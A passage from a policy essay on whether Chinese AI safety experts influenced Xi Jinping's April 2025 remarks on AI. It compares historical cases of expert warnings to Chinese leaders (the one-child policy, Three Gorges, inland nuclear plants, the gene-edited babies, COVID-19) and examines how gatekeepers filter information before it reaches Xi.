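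Xue's career makes this more plausible. He has lectured to the Politburo three times, most recently in November 2019, when he spoke about China's system for managing emergencies. He probably discussed measures such as monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A scholar who had taught the leaders about emergencies and believed that AI could cause one could easily have connected the two.

But officials had other possible sources for the wording in Xi's speech. Wagner and Zhou point to similar mechanisms in the ethical norms for AI that the science ministry's expert committee issued in 2021, and in the national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025. They conclude that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach to AI safety. The timing also makes CnAISDA itself a less likely source. If Zheng had the usual three to six months to prepare, officials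 had chosen the subject by late January, before the association's launch on 11 February. However, officials could still have added a phrase to Xi's speech late in the process, and the association's members had been making the same argument since 2023.

The resemblance is also weakest on the most important point, the risks themselves. The association's founding document named catastrophic and existential risks, but Xi's published remarks did not. Either his speechwriters borrowed the association's remedy without mentioning those risks, or they applied a familiar remedy from emergency planning to AI. The readout fits both explanations equally well.

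A second parallel in wording is weaker. Xi called AI an international public good, and Singer traces the phrase to the 2024 Venice statement by Chinese and Western scientists, which Xue signed. ChinaTalk points out that Xue and his colleagues had called AI *safety* a global public good, because preventing a disaster in one country protects the others. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a passage about helping poorer countries use the technology, so even if he borrowed the words, he was making a different point.

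ChinaTalk also cites as evidence that both men who have briefed the Politburo on AI have spoken about its risks. Gao's record does not support the argument. Officials could not have chosen him for his paper on the dangers of very advanced AI, which appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture. Zheng's known remarks came before his lecture, but many Chinese scientists have called AI a double-edged sword, and ChinaTalk itself writes that the party picks lecturers to deliver what Xi expects.

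The timing of both sessions suggests that they mostly broadcast decisions the leaders had already made. The 2018 session followed the national AI plan of 2017, and the April 2025 session followed the Third Plenum of July 2024, which had adopted the goal of a system for supervising AI safety. An expert who wanted to influence what Xi said in April 2025 would have had a better chance in the year before the plenum than at the session itself.

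Scholars may still have influenced Xi's wording more slowly. Xue chaired the committee that issued the 2021 norms, so one of the official precedents for that wording came from a group led by a scholar who takes catastrophic risk seriously. The wording may have passed from experts into a ministry's guidance and, four years later, into the general secretary's speech, though no public document connects the guidance to the speech. If so, AI safety scholars helped supply the vocabulary, and Xi's staff used it without committing him to the scholars' view of the danger. Xi came closer to that view in July 2026, when he spoke publicly of preventing loss of control.

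## How have earlier warnings about dangerous technologies fared?

Chinese experts have warned their leaders about scientific and technological dangers for decades. The older disputes are easier to study than the one over AI because some participants have published their letters or spoken about what happened, and the outcomes are now known. Five of the best-known disputes concerned population growth, the Three Gorges dam, nuclear power, gene-edited babies and COVID-19. The leaders acted within days in some cases and resisted the experts' advice for more than a decade in others.

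### Song Jian and the one-child policy

Song Jian was one of China's leading specialists in missile guidance before he turned to population research in the late 1970s. He had few rivals in his new field because Mao's campaigns had wrecked sociology and demography, while most defence scientists could go on working, as the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh explains in *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UC Irvine, 2010). Song also had access to computers and the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser.

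At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, Song came across the ideas of the Club of Rome, an international group whose report *The Limits to Growth* had used computer models to warn of overpopulation and exhausted resources. He began to treat China's population as an engineer treats a missile, steering it towards a target by controlling the number of children per woman. His group put China's ideal population in a hundred years at 650 to 700 million, about two-thirds of its population at the time, and calculated the best path to it. The number of children per woman would have to fall to one by 1985, stay there for 20 to 40 years, and then slowly return to 2.1, the level at which a population replaces itself. Song projected that China would have about four billion people by 2080 if women had three children each.

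His mathematics was more reliable than the data he used. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that nobody had dependable population data at the time. The most frightening projection also assumed that women would have more children than they were already having. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that compulsory birth limits had cut the fertility rate from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

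Song's findings reached the leaders through other scientists. He and his colleagues presented them to members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two vice premiers, Chen Muhua and Wang Zhen, backed the work. It then went to Chen Yun, the most influential leader after Deng Xiaoping. Zhao Ziyang and Hu Yaobang doubted that a universal one-child limit was feasible. Liang Zhongtang, the policy's best-known internal critic, argued in key meetings that many rural families would find having only one child unthinkable. Song won over many of the policymakers at a secret meeting in April 1980, and in September the party defended the new limit in an open letter that every newspaper printed. Top officials had first learned of his work in February, so his warning passed all five steps in about seven months.

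Scholars disagree about how much Song influenced the policy. Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, argues that he redefined the population problem and persuaded the leaders that his solution was "the only way out". Whyte and colleagues think he had less influence. They point out that the leaders were already considering a one-child rule in 1978, because they wanted income per person to rise faster, and that Song's projections then supplied a scientific justification. Liang, who took part in the debates, also thinks Greenhalgh overstates Song's influence. The dates suggest that the idea did not come from Song. But the doubts of Zhao and Hu suggest that the leaders had not settled how strict the rule should be, so Song may well have made it harsher and hastened its adoption.

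The advice was bad, whatever his share of the responsibility. Whyte (2015) notes in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* that a two-child limit and a minimum marriage age of 25 could have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000. In 1983 alone, the authorities carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them against people's will. Fertility nevertheless fluctuated for most of the 1980s and was higher in 1990 than in 1980.

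Researchers still disagree about the size of the policy's effect. Whyte and colleagues dismiss the official claim that it prevented 400 million births, because fertility had already fallen steeply and economic growth would have lowered it further. The demographer Daniel Goodkind disagrees with them in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, estimating that China would have had well over half a billion more people by 2017 if it had set no birth limits since 1970. His figure includes the effect of the 1970s campaign, so even if he is right, it doesn't show that China needed the stricter rule of 1980.

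Song suffered no penalty for his mistake. He joined the State Council in 1986 and later became president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. His case is a reason for caution about giving experts more influence over China's leaders. He was eminent and, as far as anyone can tell, sincere. His own model predicted the catastrophe that alarmed him, and few of the people he briefed could check the model.

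### The campaign to end the one-child policy

By the turn of the century, Chinese fertility was well below the replacement level and experts were issuing the opposite warning. Scholars from leading population institutes formed a team in 2001 and jointly appealed to policymakers in April 2004, January 2009 and January 2015. They warned that the country was ageing quickly and that too few girls were being born, because couples limited to one child were aborting female fetuses. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016) describe the campaign in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*. Gu was one of the campaign's leaders, so the article is partly an account of his own efforts.

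The leaders mainly objected that births would surge if they relaxed the limit. White (2019), in *Policy Case Study*, writes that this fear repeatedly outweighed the specialists' advice. The demographers had evidence against a surge from a 2007–2009 pilot study in Jiangsu province, in which researchers found that most couples had small families by choice rather than because of the rules.

Officials also had a reason to distrust low figures. Local governments had been hiding births for years to meet their quotas, so a low census count could mean that more families had concealed children. But the family planning authorities had an interest in high figures. The 2000 census showed a fertility rate of 1.22, which officials revised upward to 1.8, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026). In 2007 a spokesman for the family planning commission said that a rate of 1.2 would make its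 policies unnecessary. Any leader who relied on the commission's numbers would have thought the demographers were exaggerating.

The government relaxed the one-child policy in November 2013, nine and a half years after the first appeal, and announced a general two-child limit in October 2015. White attributes the change to the 2010 census results and the new leadership under Xi. In October 2012, a foundation close to the State Council's Development Research Center had recommended a two-child policy by 2015, and the government met that date. In March 2013, the leaders had also merged the family planning commission into the health ministry, so the commission no longer had a separate say in policy. The feared surge in births did not come, and only 1.69 million of the more than 11 million couples who became eligible for a second child under the 2013 change had applied by August 2015.

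For most of that decade, the warning seems to have stopped at the fourth step, the leader's instruction. The demographers wrote appeals and published their findings openly, and White writes that the leaders knew of the warning but were not convinced. Wang and colleagues add that some leaders had made population control part of their claim to legitimacy. For them, accepting the advice would have meant admitting that the party had caused great suffering for little purpose.

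### Huang Wanli and the Three Gorges dam

The hydrologist Huang Wanli correctly warned about one large dam before he opposed another. He had earned degrees in America and worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that builds dams, before returning to China. In 1957 he objected to the Sanmenxia dam on the Yellow River because silt would collect behind it. The government built it anyway, the reservoir filled with silt within a few years of opening, and engineers had to rebuild the dam to let the silt through. The party labelled Huang a rightist during the purge of 1957, and his career did not benefit from his having been right.

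His objection to the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze was also about sediment. In an interview published by Probe International (1994), he said that coarse material on the river bed would not pass through the dam and would block the harbour of Chongqing, a large city upstream. Probe International is a Canadian group that campaigned against the dam. Much of what foreigners know about the opposition comes from its translations, which give more space to the critics than to the engineers who answered them.

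The dam's critics nearly succeeded in January 1989. A government advisory body had submitted an unfavourable report in 1986, and opposition was growing among delegates to the national legislature. Yao Yilin, the vice premier in charge of examining the project, then announced that work could not begin within five years, according to Probe International. But after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests that June, the authorities jailed Dai Qing, a journalist who had published a book of the critics' essays. Premier Li Peng, an engineer who strongly favoured the dam, put it back on the agenda. Human Rights Watch describes him and other top leaders as intent on denying the dam's opponents a public forum.

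The critics used nearly every channel open to them:

- **The official feasibility study.** The government appointed 412 experts in the late 1980s. Guo Laixi, a geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was among the few who refused to sign the final report, as he told Dai Qing in *Expert who refused to sign off on Three Gorges* (2004).
- **The academy.** A group of specialists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences visited the site and submitted a critical report. Nobody paid attention to it, according to a letter from Li Rui to the party leader Jiang Zemin and the Standing Committee, which Probe International translated.
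- **Personal standing.** Li Rui himself had been Mao's secretary and a vice minister of water resources. He reported that many veteran party members opposed the dam in meetings but had nowhere to take their views.
- **The legislature.** In an interview with Dai Qing, which Probe International (2011) published, the delegate Huang Shunxing said that officials obstructed his attempts to learn about the project before the vote in 1992. About a third of the delegates voted against it or abstained, an extraordinary protest in a body that normally approves everything, but the resolution still passed.

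Once construction was under way, the critics reduced their demands. In March 2000 the hydrologist Lu Qinkan and dozens of colleagues petitioned the leaders to keep the reservoir at 156 metres above sea level initially, as the legislature had approved, before raising it to 175. The lower level would displace fewer people at first and let engineers see how much sediment collected near Chongqing. The State Council committee responsible for building the dam replied, and in June Lu and 52 others wrote again to Jiang, Li Peng and Premier Zhu Rongji, according to Probe International's *Respect initial Three Gorges dam plan or risk disaster, Chinese experts warn* (2000).

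That November, a Chinese science journal published their appeal, *The Initial Program of Storing Water at a 156-Metre Level* (2000), with 55 signatories. It quoted Zhou Enlai's 1972 warning that if something went wrong on the Yangtze, cutting off heads would not be enough to make up for it. In a third petition in March 2003, Lu added that a lower reservoir would do less damage if someone attacked the dam, according to Probe International (2003). The operators held the water at about 156 metres from 2006 but raised it to 175 metres in 2010, only a year after the date the petitioners had opposed.

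It is unclear who read all these letters. The 2000 petition got past the second step only in the sense that it received an answer, which came from an interested party. Li Rui had the rank to reach the Standing Committee directly, so his warning probably failed because the leaders had already made up their minds. Huang wrote to the authorities repeatedly until his death in 2001 but never changed the decision.

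The dam's record does not fully vindicate him. Chongqing's harbour has not closed, partly because newer dams upstream trap much of the sediment. The critics were closer to the truth on other points. The South China Morning Post reported that internal letters between a Tsinghua professor and the head of the construction committee acknowledged that the dam could hold back less floodwater than the government had declared. In May 2011 the State Council said the project had urgent problems with resettlement, landslides and the environment.

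### He Zuoxiu and the inland nuclear plants

Five days after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections. Energy companies had been preparing to build the country's first inland plants, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi provinces. All three would have drawn cooling water from the Yangtze basin, which supplies hundreds of millions of people.

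He Zuoxiu, a physicist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became the most prominent opponent of inland nuclear plants. He had worked on China's hydrogen bomb and had long defended the party's positions in disputes about science, so officials could not easily call him an enemy of nuclear technology or of the state. He argued, mainly in articles and interviews, that an inland accident could contaminate rivers and groundwater that people had no way to replace, and that China was expanding nuclear power much faster than it could train people to run it safely. Other academicians and the nuclear companies replied that modern reactors were safe enough for inland sites and that many countries already had inland plants.

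He had allies in government. A researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center also wrote against the inland plants. In Wangjiang county, across the Yangtze from the Jiangxi site, retired officials drew up a petition against the project, and the county government asked for it to stop.

In October 2012, nineteen months after the Fukushima accident, the State Council resumed approvals of nuclear plants but ruled out inland ones until the end of 2015. In May 2015 the physicist He Zuoxiu told *The Guardian* that the plans for expansion were "insane". By 2025 the government had approved dozens more reactors, all of them on the coast, and had still not allowed construction at the inland sites.

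He cannot have caused the pause of March 2011, because Fukushima explains it completely. He and the other opponents may have helped prolong it, although public anxiety and slower growth in electricity demand also favoured a longer pause. The leaders adopted the part of his advice that left the nuclear programme intact. His wider call for slower nuclear growth went no further than the fourth step, since no leader is known to have endorsed it.

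### The gene-edited babies

On 26 November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had altered the genes of twin girls before birth to try to make them resistant to HIV. That day, 122 Chinese scientists published a joint statement on the social media site Weibo. They called the experiment "crazy", said it had opened Pandora's box, and asked the authorities to investigate and to pass laws quickly.

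The statement went to the public rather than to the leadership, and officials were already under pressure from abroad. Within three days the science ministry had ordered the people involved to stop their work. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

Ministries had issued ethical guidelines in 2003 that barred researchers from implanting embryos used in experiments, but the guidelines carried no real penalties. The leaders now replaced them with institutions and laws:

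- In July 2019 the reform commission, which Xi chairs, approved a plan for a national committee on ethics in science and technology.
- The civil code of May 2020 required medical research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, human health and ethics.
- A biosecurity law followed in October 2020.
- In December 2020 the legislature made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos, with up to seven years in prison for serious cases.

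A warning that began on social media led to action at the top of the party within eight months and to criminal penalties in just over two years. The scientists deserve some of the credit because they showed that their profession wanted the rules and told officials what to ask for. But they were protesting something that had already happened, and almost nobody influential defended He Jiankui. The new rules also left the rest of Chinese biotechnology free to grow. When the party and government issued general guidelines on scientific ethics in March 2022, they named AI, medicine and the life sciences as priorities for legislation.

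### The first weeks of COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan were seeing patients with an unknown pneumonia by the end of December 2019, about a month after Xue Lan's Politburo lecture on emergencies. China had built an electronic system after the 2003 SARS epidemic so that hospitals could report such cases directly to Beijing, but local health officials told hospitals to clear reports with them first. On 3 January 2020 the police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues in an online chat. The city announced no new cases for much of the next two weeks, while local political meetings were being held.

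These warnings stopped mainly at the second step, with gatekeepers in Wuhan, but the leaders in Beijing had some information. Xi later said that he had given instructions about the outbreak at a Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. The party has not published those instructions, and no visible change followed. On 14 January the head of the national health commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public received no such warning for another six days. Wuhan's mayor later said that he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information, so local officials were not solely to blame.

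The delay ended when senior specialists with national reputations visited Wuhan on 19 January. One was Zhong Nanshan, a member of the engineering academy who had become famous during SARS. The team learned that medical staff had caught the disease, which meant it was passing between people, and briefed the government in Beijing the next day. Xi publicly ordered officials to contain the virus, Zhong told the country on television that it was contagious, and the authorities sealed off Wuhan on 23 January.

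The experts' warning took four days to produce one of the most drastic public health measures in modern history. The experts succeeded where the Wuhan doctors had failed because the national government had sent them, so local officials could not keep their findings from Beijing. The danger was also much harder to deny by then, since Thailand and Japan had reported cases.

### The exit from zero-COVID

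This success led to the zero-COVID policy, which used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to eliminate every outbreak. The policy kept deaths very low for two years, and Xi claimed it as a personal achievement. The highly contagious Omicron variant then made it far harder to maintain. In April 2022, during a long lockdown in Shanghai, Zhong and a colleague wrote in a scientific journal that China could not pursue zero-COVID indefinitely. Censors removed Chinese versions of the article from the internet. On 5 May the Standing Committee promised to fight any words or actions that questioned the policy.

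Other experts gave the leaders a strong reason to wait. Researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere estimated that month that an uncontrolled Omicron wave could kill about 1.55 million people in six months. They also found that vaccinating the elderly and supplying antiviral drugs would greatly reduce the death toll, so their work supported a prepared exit as much as continued lockdowns.

The government loosened some rules on 11 November. A fatal apartment fire in Urumqi on 24 November set off protests in several cities, and many people blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the remaining controls. By then local budgets were strained and the virus was spreading despite the restrictions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a letter from Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had helped advisers who wanted to reopen.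 If so, his warning about factories and supply chains may have had more influence than an academician's article about medicine.

Zhong's warning had been public for eight months when the leaders changed course. The Standing Committee's statement in May shows that they knew about such criticism, so the failure was at the fourth step, not with the gatekeepers. They then acted on the experts' conclusion without the preparations that went with it. Only about two-fifths of people over 80 had received a booster dose. The government acknowledged nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, while several outside estimates for the whole wave are between one and two million.

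### What the successful warnings have in common

Five chosen cases cannot prove a rule. All five are famous, so they leave out warnings that a secretary quietly set aside, and they span four decades and very different leaders. But they can show that a supposed condition for success is unnecessary, because one warning that succeeded without it is enough to disprove it. The table treats the two warnings about population and the two about COVID-19 separately.

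| Warning | Measured threat | Sponsor at the top | Low cost to a favoured project | Visible accident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song's projections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Adopted in about seven months |
| Appeals against the one-child policy | Yes | Not until about 2012 | No | No | First change after nine and a half years |
| Three Gorges objections | In part | No | No | Sanmenxia, decades earlier | Delay in 1989, then construction |
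| Inland nuclear plants | In part | Not known | Yes | Fukushima | Inland ban after 19 months |
| Gene-edited babies | No | Yes, after the event | Yes | Yes | New institutions within eight months |
| Wuhan outbreak | In part | Yes, from 20 January | No | Yes | Lockdown after four days |
| Appeals against zero-COVID | Yes | Not known | No | Yes | Abrupt exit after eight months |

Quantifying the threat helps a warning least, because numbers seem to strengthen whichever side a leader is inclined to believe. Song's figures impressed the leaders, but the demographers who opposed his policy had much better figures and waited almost ten years. The 122 scientists gave no estimate of harm, yet they won criminal penalties for the practice they opposed. During zero-COVID, the most widely cited number gave the leaders a reason to keep the policy they already preferred.

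A sponsor appears to matter more, although this is hard to test. Every successful warning ends with a leader who supports it, so the sponsor may be part of the success rather than its cause. Song's case avoids this problem because two vice premiers backed him before the decision. Opponents of the Three Gorges dam also had eminent supporters, but most were retired or held honorary posts, while Li Peng, who supported the dam, was premier. The one-child policy changed only after the leaders who had defended it left office.

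The leaders could accept the advice on nuclear power and gene editing without giving up either industry, which explains much of what they did. Song's advice also did little harm to their plans, since it offered a faster route to higher incomes. The Wuhan lockdown is the clear exception. It stopped the economy of a city of 11 million people and then much of the country's, yet Xi approved it within days. The leaders were willing to accept enormous economic damage once the alternative was an epidemic they could already see.

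Each of the fast decisions since 2011 followed a visible accident, sometimes abroad, as with Fukushima. But an accident was not enough by itself. The Sanmenxia dam on the Yellow River had failed just as Huang Wanli predicted, yet the builders of the Three Gorges dam answered that the Yangtze carried less silt and that they had learned how to flush it out. The 1980 case is the only one in which leaders adopted a drastic policy to prevent a disaster that nobody had yet seen, and they justified it with a forecast by Song Jian.

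## What is filtered out before it reaches Xi Jinping?

The demographers who opposed the one-child policy reached China's leaders but failed to persuade them. Other warnings never reach them. An expert may decide not to write or leave out the alarming part, and an official may decline to forward the report. Outsiders rarely see what was withheld. The evidence comes from research on autocratic rulers, interviews with people who write for China's leaders, and a few opinions that became public through other channels.

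### Why rulers hear less than they should

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which repression makes people hide their discontent, so the ruler is less secure because he no longer knows who opposes him. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a very repressive regime also hides the ruler's true popularity from the opposition. He may therefore put up with some ignorance of his popularity because his opponents share it, but he gets no such advantage from being ignorant about a dangerous technology.

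A ruler who wants better information can allow a free press, but then citizens also learn about his failings. He can instead rely on officials and secret services, but their reports may be unreliable. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, describe how his choice of subordinates makes this worse. A capable subordinate is better at recognising a real threat, but is also more likely to side with the ruler's enemies when the ruler is weak. An insecure ruler therefore prefers loyal but less able people and ends up in an "informational bubble" of his own making. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, also by Egorov and Sonin, models a vicious circle in which repression makes losing power worse for the ruler, so he values loyalty even more and makes worse decisions.

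Research on China only partly supports this theory. Egorov and Sonin cite a study that found that Mao purged the most competent members of the elite during the Cultural Revolution and replaced them with mediocre ones. Another study found that after Mao the party avoided the problem by rotating officials between jobs and promoting from within. A third found that personal connections mattered a great deal in promotions at the highest level. All the data on promotions after Mao predate most of Xi's rule.

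Competent officials can also mislead a leader. In ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, the political scientist Tyler Jost says that officials who are shut out of decisions put their effort into working out what the leader already believes. They then look for facts that support it, or write a report so bland that they are safe whatever happens. A leader could allow for this by distrusting agreeable reports, but Jost thinks few do so enough, because people enjoy hearing that they are right.

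Jost compares two crises under Mao. In the spring of 1962, Mao feared an invasion from Taiwan. Diplomats and generals discussed the danger candidly with him, and the foreign ministry asked the American ambassador in Warsaw whether the United States supported an attack. President Kennedy personally approved a reply that it did not. Chinese officials sent the message to Mao and senior Politburo members, and Mao held back.

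By March 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the foreign policy bureaucracy. Mao ordered an ambush on the Soviet border, expecting the Soviet Union to back down. It escalated instead, and by autumn its leaders were making veiled nuclear threats. Mao had made a much better decision in the earlier crisis, when officials could tell him things he did not know. His circumstances had also changed in other ways between the two crises, so the loss of good advice can't explain the whole difference.

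Leaders sometimes learn the truth informally. Before China invaded Vietnam in 1979, Deng Xiaoping got most of his good information about the army's weakness from private conversations, because people were afraid to speak frankly in formal meetings. By the time he heard it, he had publicly committed to the war and could not easily withdraw. A scientist who knows a leader personally may likewise be able to say more in private than in an official report, though perhaps too late to matter.

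Warnings can also be lost when nobody intends to suppress them. A report may pass through its author's institution, a local party office, the General Office's editors and a personal secretary. If each of these four had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the alarming part intact, a figure invented for illustration, only about two in five such reports would reach the leader with that part intact. The General Office also receives more than 10,000 reports a year, or over 27 a day, and the leader's time is short, so its staff have to leave most of them out.

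### What people who write internal reports are afraid of

In 2022 the Associated Press interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists about internal reference reports. They said that as Xi gathered power, directly questioning the party line had become risky even in these confidential documents.

One academic described an exchange among specialists after Russia invaded Ukraine. An expert had written an internal report suggesting that China's foreign minister call his Ukrainian counterpart. The call took place about a week later, and colleagues congratulated the expert in a group chat. One of them then proposed another report, recommending that Xi himself speak to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. According to the academic, the expert replied that writing it would end any chance of submitting future reports.

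Xi did call Zelenskyy in April 2023, fourteen months after the invasion. He was evidently open to the idea eventually, but the expert thought it dangerous to suggest it before Xi had shown any interest. The penalty the expert feared is close to the one Zhao found in separate interviews, where the worst an author could expect was to lose a leader's attention. That is milder than prison, but it can be enough to keep a specialist quiet because promotions and bonuses now depend partly on these reports.

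Journalists described greater risks. A Xinhua reporter famous for internal reports that helped bring down a senior executive at a state company can no longer publish such reports. A close associate of the reporter told the Associated Press that Xinhua used to have the power to protect him. Two other journalists, one of them no longer in state media, said that electronic surveillance makes it harder to share sensitive information.

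Internet censorship causes further distortion. Internal reports increasingly draw on social media, and some consist largely of posts. Because censors have already removed many of the most critical posts, a report can accurately summarise what is online and still mislead the leaders about what people think.

Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that "powerful leaders become hostages", living in "cocoons" that protect them but also shield them from information they need. He argued that a Xinhua reporter's internal reports from Wuhan had lulled officials into thinking the COVID-19 outbreak was under control. On this view, a leader can receive a confidential report from the scene and still be badly informed, because witnesses are afraid to talk to its author.

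Reporting for the public, which can supply material for internal reports, has also become harder. In 2024, the *Beijing News* revealed that tankers carried fuel and then food without proper cleaning. According to CECC's *China Monitor #3*, a bulletin from a US government commission on human rights in China, one of the paper's reporters later said that staff no longer write about citizens' complaints about such problems, even when they have evidence. Another journalist, Li Wei'ao, said that censors had removed 10 of the 43 reports he wrote in a year.

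Officials have their own reasons for caution. The party punished almost 900,000 officials in 2024, nearly five times as many as in 2012, according to a separate Associated Press investigation. Most cases concern corruption or breaches of party discipline, and there is no count of people punished for honest advice. But an official who has broken rules has good reason not to annoy a superior. Loyalty to Xi offers limited protection, since some of the generals purged in recent years were men he had promoted. One Taiwanese scholar quoted in CECC's *China Monitor #1* says that "lower-level actors compete for resources and report on one another".

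The interviews are better evidence about authors than about Xi. Most people who described their own experience to the Associated Press did so anonymously, and the agency acknowledged that the effect on decisions was unclear. Jost similarly notes that most accounts of fear come from low in the hierarchy, and that outsiders don't know whether the officials who deal with Xi directly are just as afraid.

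### Hu Wei's essay on Ukraine

Hu Wei, a political scientist in Shanghai, tried to go around the gatekeepers. He already had an official advisory position as vice-chairman of a policy research centre under the Counsellors' Office of the State Council. He wrote *Possible Outcomes of the Russo-Ukrainian War and China's Choice* on 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and submitted it to the Chinese edition of the US-China Perception Monitor, a website run by the US-based Carter Center.

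Hu argued that Russia's advance was faltering and that China should give up its neutrality and cut ties with Vladimir Putin as soon as possible. Otherwise, he warned, China would be on the losing side and face further containment by the United States and its allies. Lau reported in *Ukraine war* that Hu thought China had only one or two weeks before it lost its room to manoeuvre.

Zhao Tong, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Associated Press that Hu published the essay because he worried that his bosses would not approve an internal report. According to Zhao, Hu thought senior officials might notice the essay even if censors removed it. This is a colleague's explanation, not a public statement by Hu, but it is consistent with his decision to publish on a foreign website when he had a formal channel.

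The essay appeared late on a Friday evening and spread quickly. By Sunday morning the authorities had blocked the Monitor's website in China. *Chinese article urging country to cut ties with Putin gets 1m views* (Davidson, 2022) reports that Liu Yawei, who directs the Carter Center's China programme, called this "highly unusual" because censors normally block only the offending article. The Monitor later reported more than 1.5 million views, hundreds of thousands of them in China.

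Hu may well have reached senior officials, since such a strong reaction suggests that someone important noticed, but he did not change policy. Beijing "roundly rejected" his recommendation, according to CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the War in Ukraine, 2 Years on*. Publishing it may even have hurt his case by turning private advice into a public challenge that the leaders could not be seen to accept.

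The Monitor says that the authorities investigated Hu and that he later faced repercussions, which it does not specify. He wrote for the site again a year later. In *Reflections on the First Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, he predicted that China's newly published position paper on Ukraine would have no real effect on the war. He also wrote that wise leaders, unlike foolish ones, can correct mistakes quickly.

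An official who had blocked Hu's report could argue that China's choices did not close as fast as Hu predicted, since China was still trading heavily with both Russia and Europe years after the two weeks ran out. Gatekeepers are supposed to keep weak forecasts off a busy leader's desk, but they cannot reliably tell a weak forecast from an unwelcome one. The leader cannot judge the forecast either if they never show it to him.

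### Who stands between an expert and Xi

Cai Qi, the General Office's director, is the most important publicly named gatekeeper, and the press often calls him Xi's chief of staff. He worked with Xi in Fujian in the 1980s and in Zhejiang in the 2000s. In June 2026 he also became head of the Central Party School, as Ma (2026) reported in *Xi Jinping’s ‘chief of staff’ Cai Qi takes Central Party School helm*. His subordinates now select written reports for the leaders, check the lectures for Politburo study sessions and train senior officials, so an expert whom the General Office distrusts has few other ways to reach the leaders.

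Cai also meets experts on Xi's behalf. Each summer the leadership invites prominent specialists to holiday at Beidaihe, a seaside resort, and in August 2026 the guests included people working on frontier technology. People's Daily's *Senior CPC official visits prominent experts* (2026) reports that Cai passed on Xi's greetings and urged them to achieve more in their fields. It mentions no advice from the guests. The visit is largely ceremonial, though a scientist could presumably speak briefly with Cai, who controls much of Xi's paperwork. Cai's opinion of catastrophic AI risk is not known.

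Staff in Xi's private office can set aside a report after the General Office has approved it, and they are mostly anonymous. Ding Xuexiang is easier to identify as someone who might help or block a report. He heads the science commission, so he is probably better placed than Cai to judge whether a technical warning deserves Xi's time.

Warnings can also go to Premier Li Qiang. According to ChinaFile's *Li Qiang’s Quiet Rise* (2025), Xi appears to be delegating key parts of economic policy to him, and much of China's AI policy is also industrial policy. But a warning that reaches the premier may not reach Xi. Two of the Associated Press's sources said Xinhua sometimes ignored the previous premier, Li Keqiang, although it nominally answered to him.

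Xi's sources also share too little with one another. Jost calls a system "siloed" when each agency reports to the leader but agencies rarely check one another's claims. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) contrasts this with an "integrated" system, where agencies compete and debate, which improves what they tell the leader. The main division in China is between the armed forces and the civilian government, and Xi has kept direct control of the military instead of closing the gap. If a military AI system behaved dangerously in a test, the officers responsible could describe it to him without any civilian specialist checking their account. *Bureaucracies at War* argues that leaders tolerate such arrangements because the institutions that give the best information also make officials powerful enough to punish the leader.

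### Evidence that outside advice still gets through

An interviewee told Melbourne Asia Review that by the late 2000s the older system had become "rigid and slow", even in a crisis, and occasionally misread major national issues. Bribery also distorted it. In one case, officials in Shanxi province gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up a mine accident that had killed 38 people. According to the Associated Press, Xi's anti-corruption campaign has reduced this kind of manipulation but also made people more cautious.

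Outside experts also have more formal access than they did before the early 2010s. Shanghai's party office, for example, began taking information directly from university think tanks. By the universities' own count, officials adopted about five times as many of their reports in 2021 as in 2012.

Experts who gain more access may not write more candidly. While universities were sending more reports, the authorities tightened rules on foreign travel, meetings with foreigners and overseas collaboration. Calls for research grants also began to use more of the party's own language, as Mokry found in international relations. Chinese AI safety specialists developed many of their arguments with foreign colleagues, so limits on contact could affect both what they know and what they dare to write.

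Leaders also have several sources to compare. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* argues that communist regimes collect information through the party, state security and internal journalism, according to a summary by the National Committee on US-China Relations. *How China's leaders stay in touch with reality*, a South China Morning Post column, argues that neican, or internal reports, exist to give leaders the unvarnished truth. Xi knows the value of these reports. A former reporter who met him when he worked in Fujian told the Associated Press that Xi cultivated reporters from Xinhua and *People's Daily* there because their confidential reports could affect his career.

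Rival sources are most useful for events that many people can see. An official who hides a factory explosion has to worry that the police or a Xinhua reporter will tell Beijing about it. But for a forecast about AI, the party, the security services and Xinhua would probably all consult the same small group of specialists. If those specialists softened their views, every channel could report the same mild assessment, and Xi might take the agreement as confirmation.

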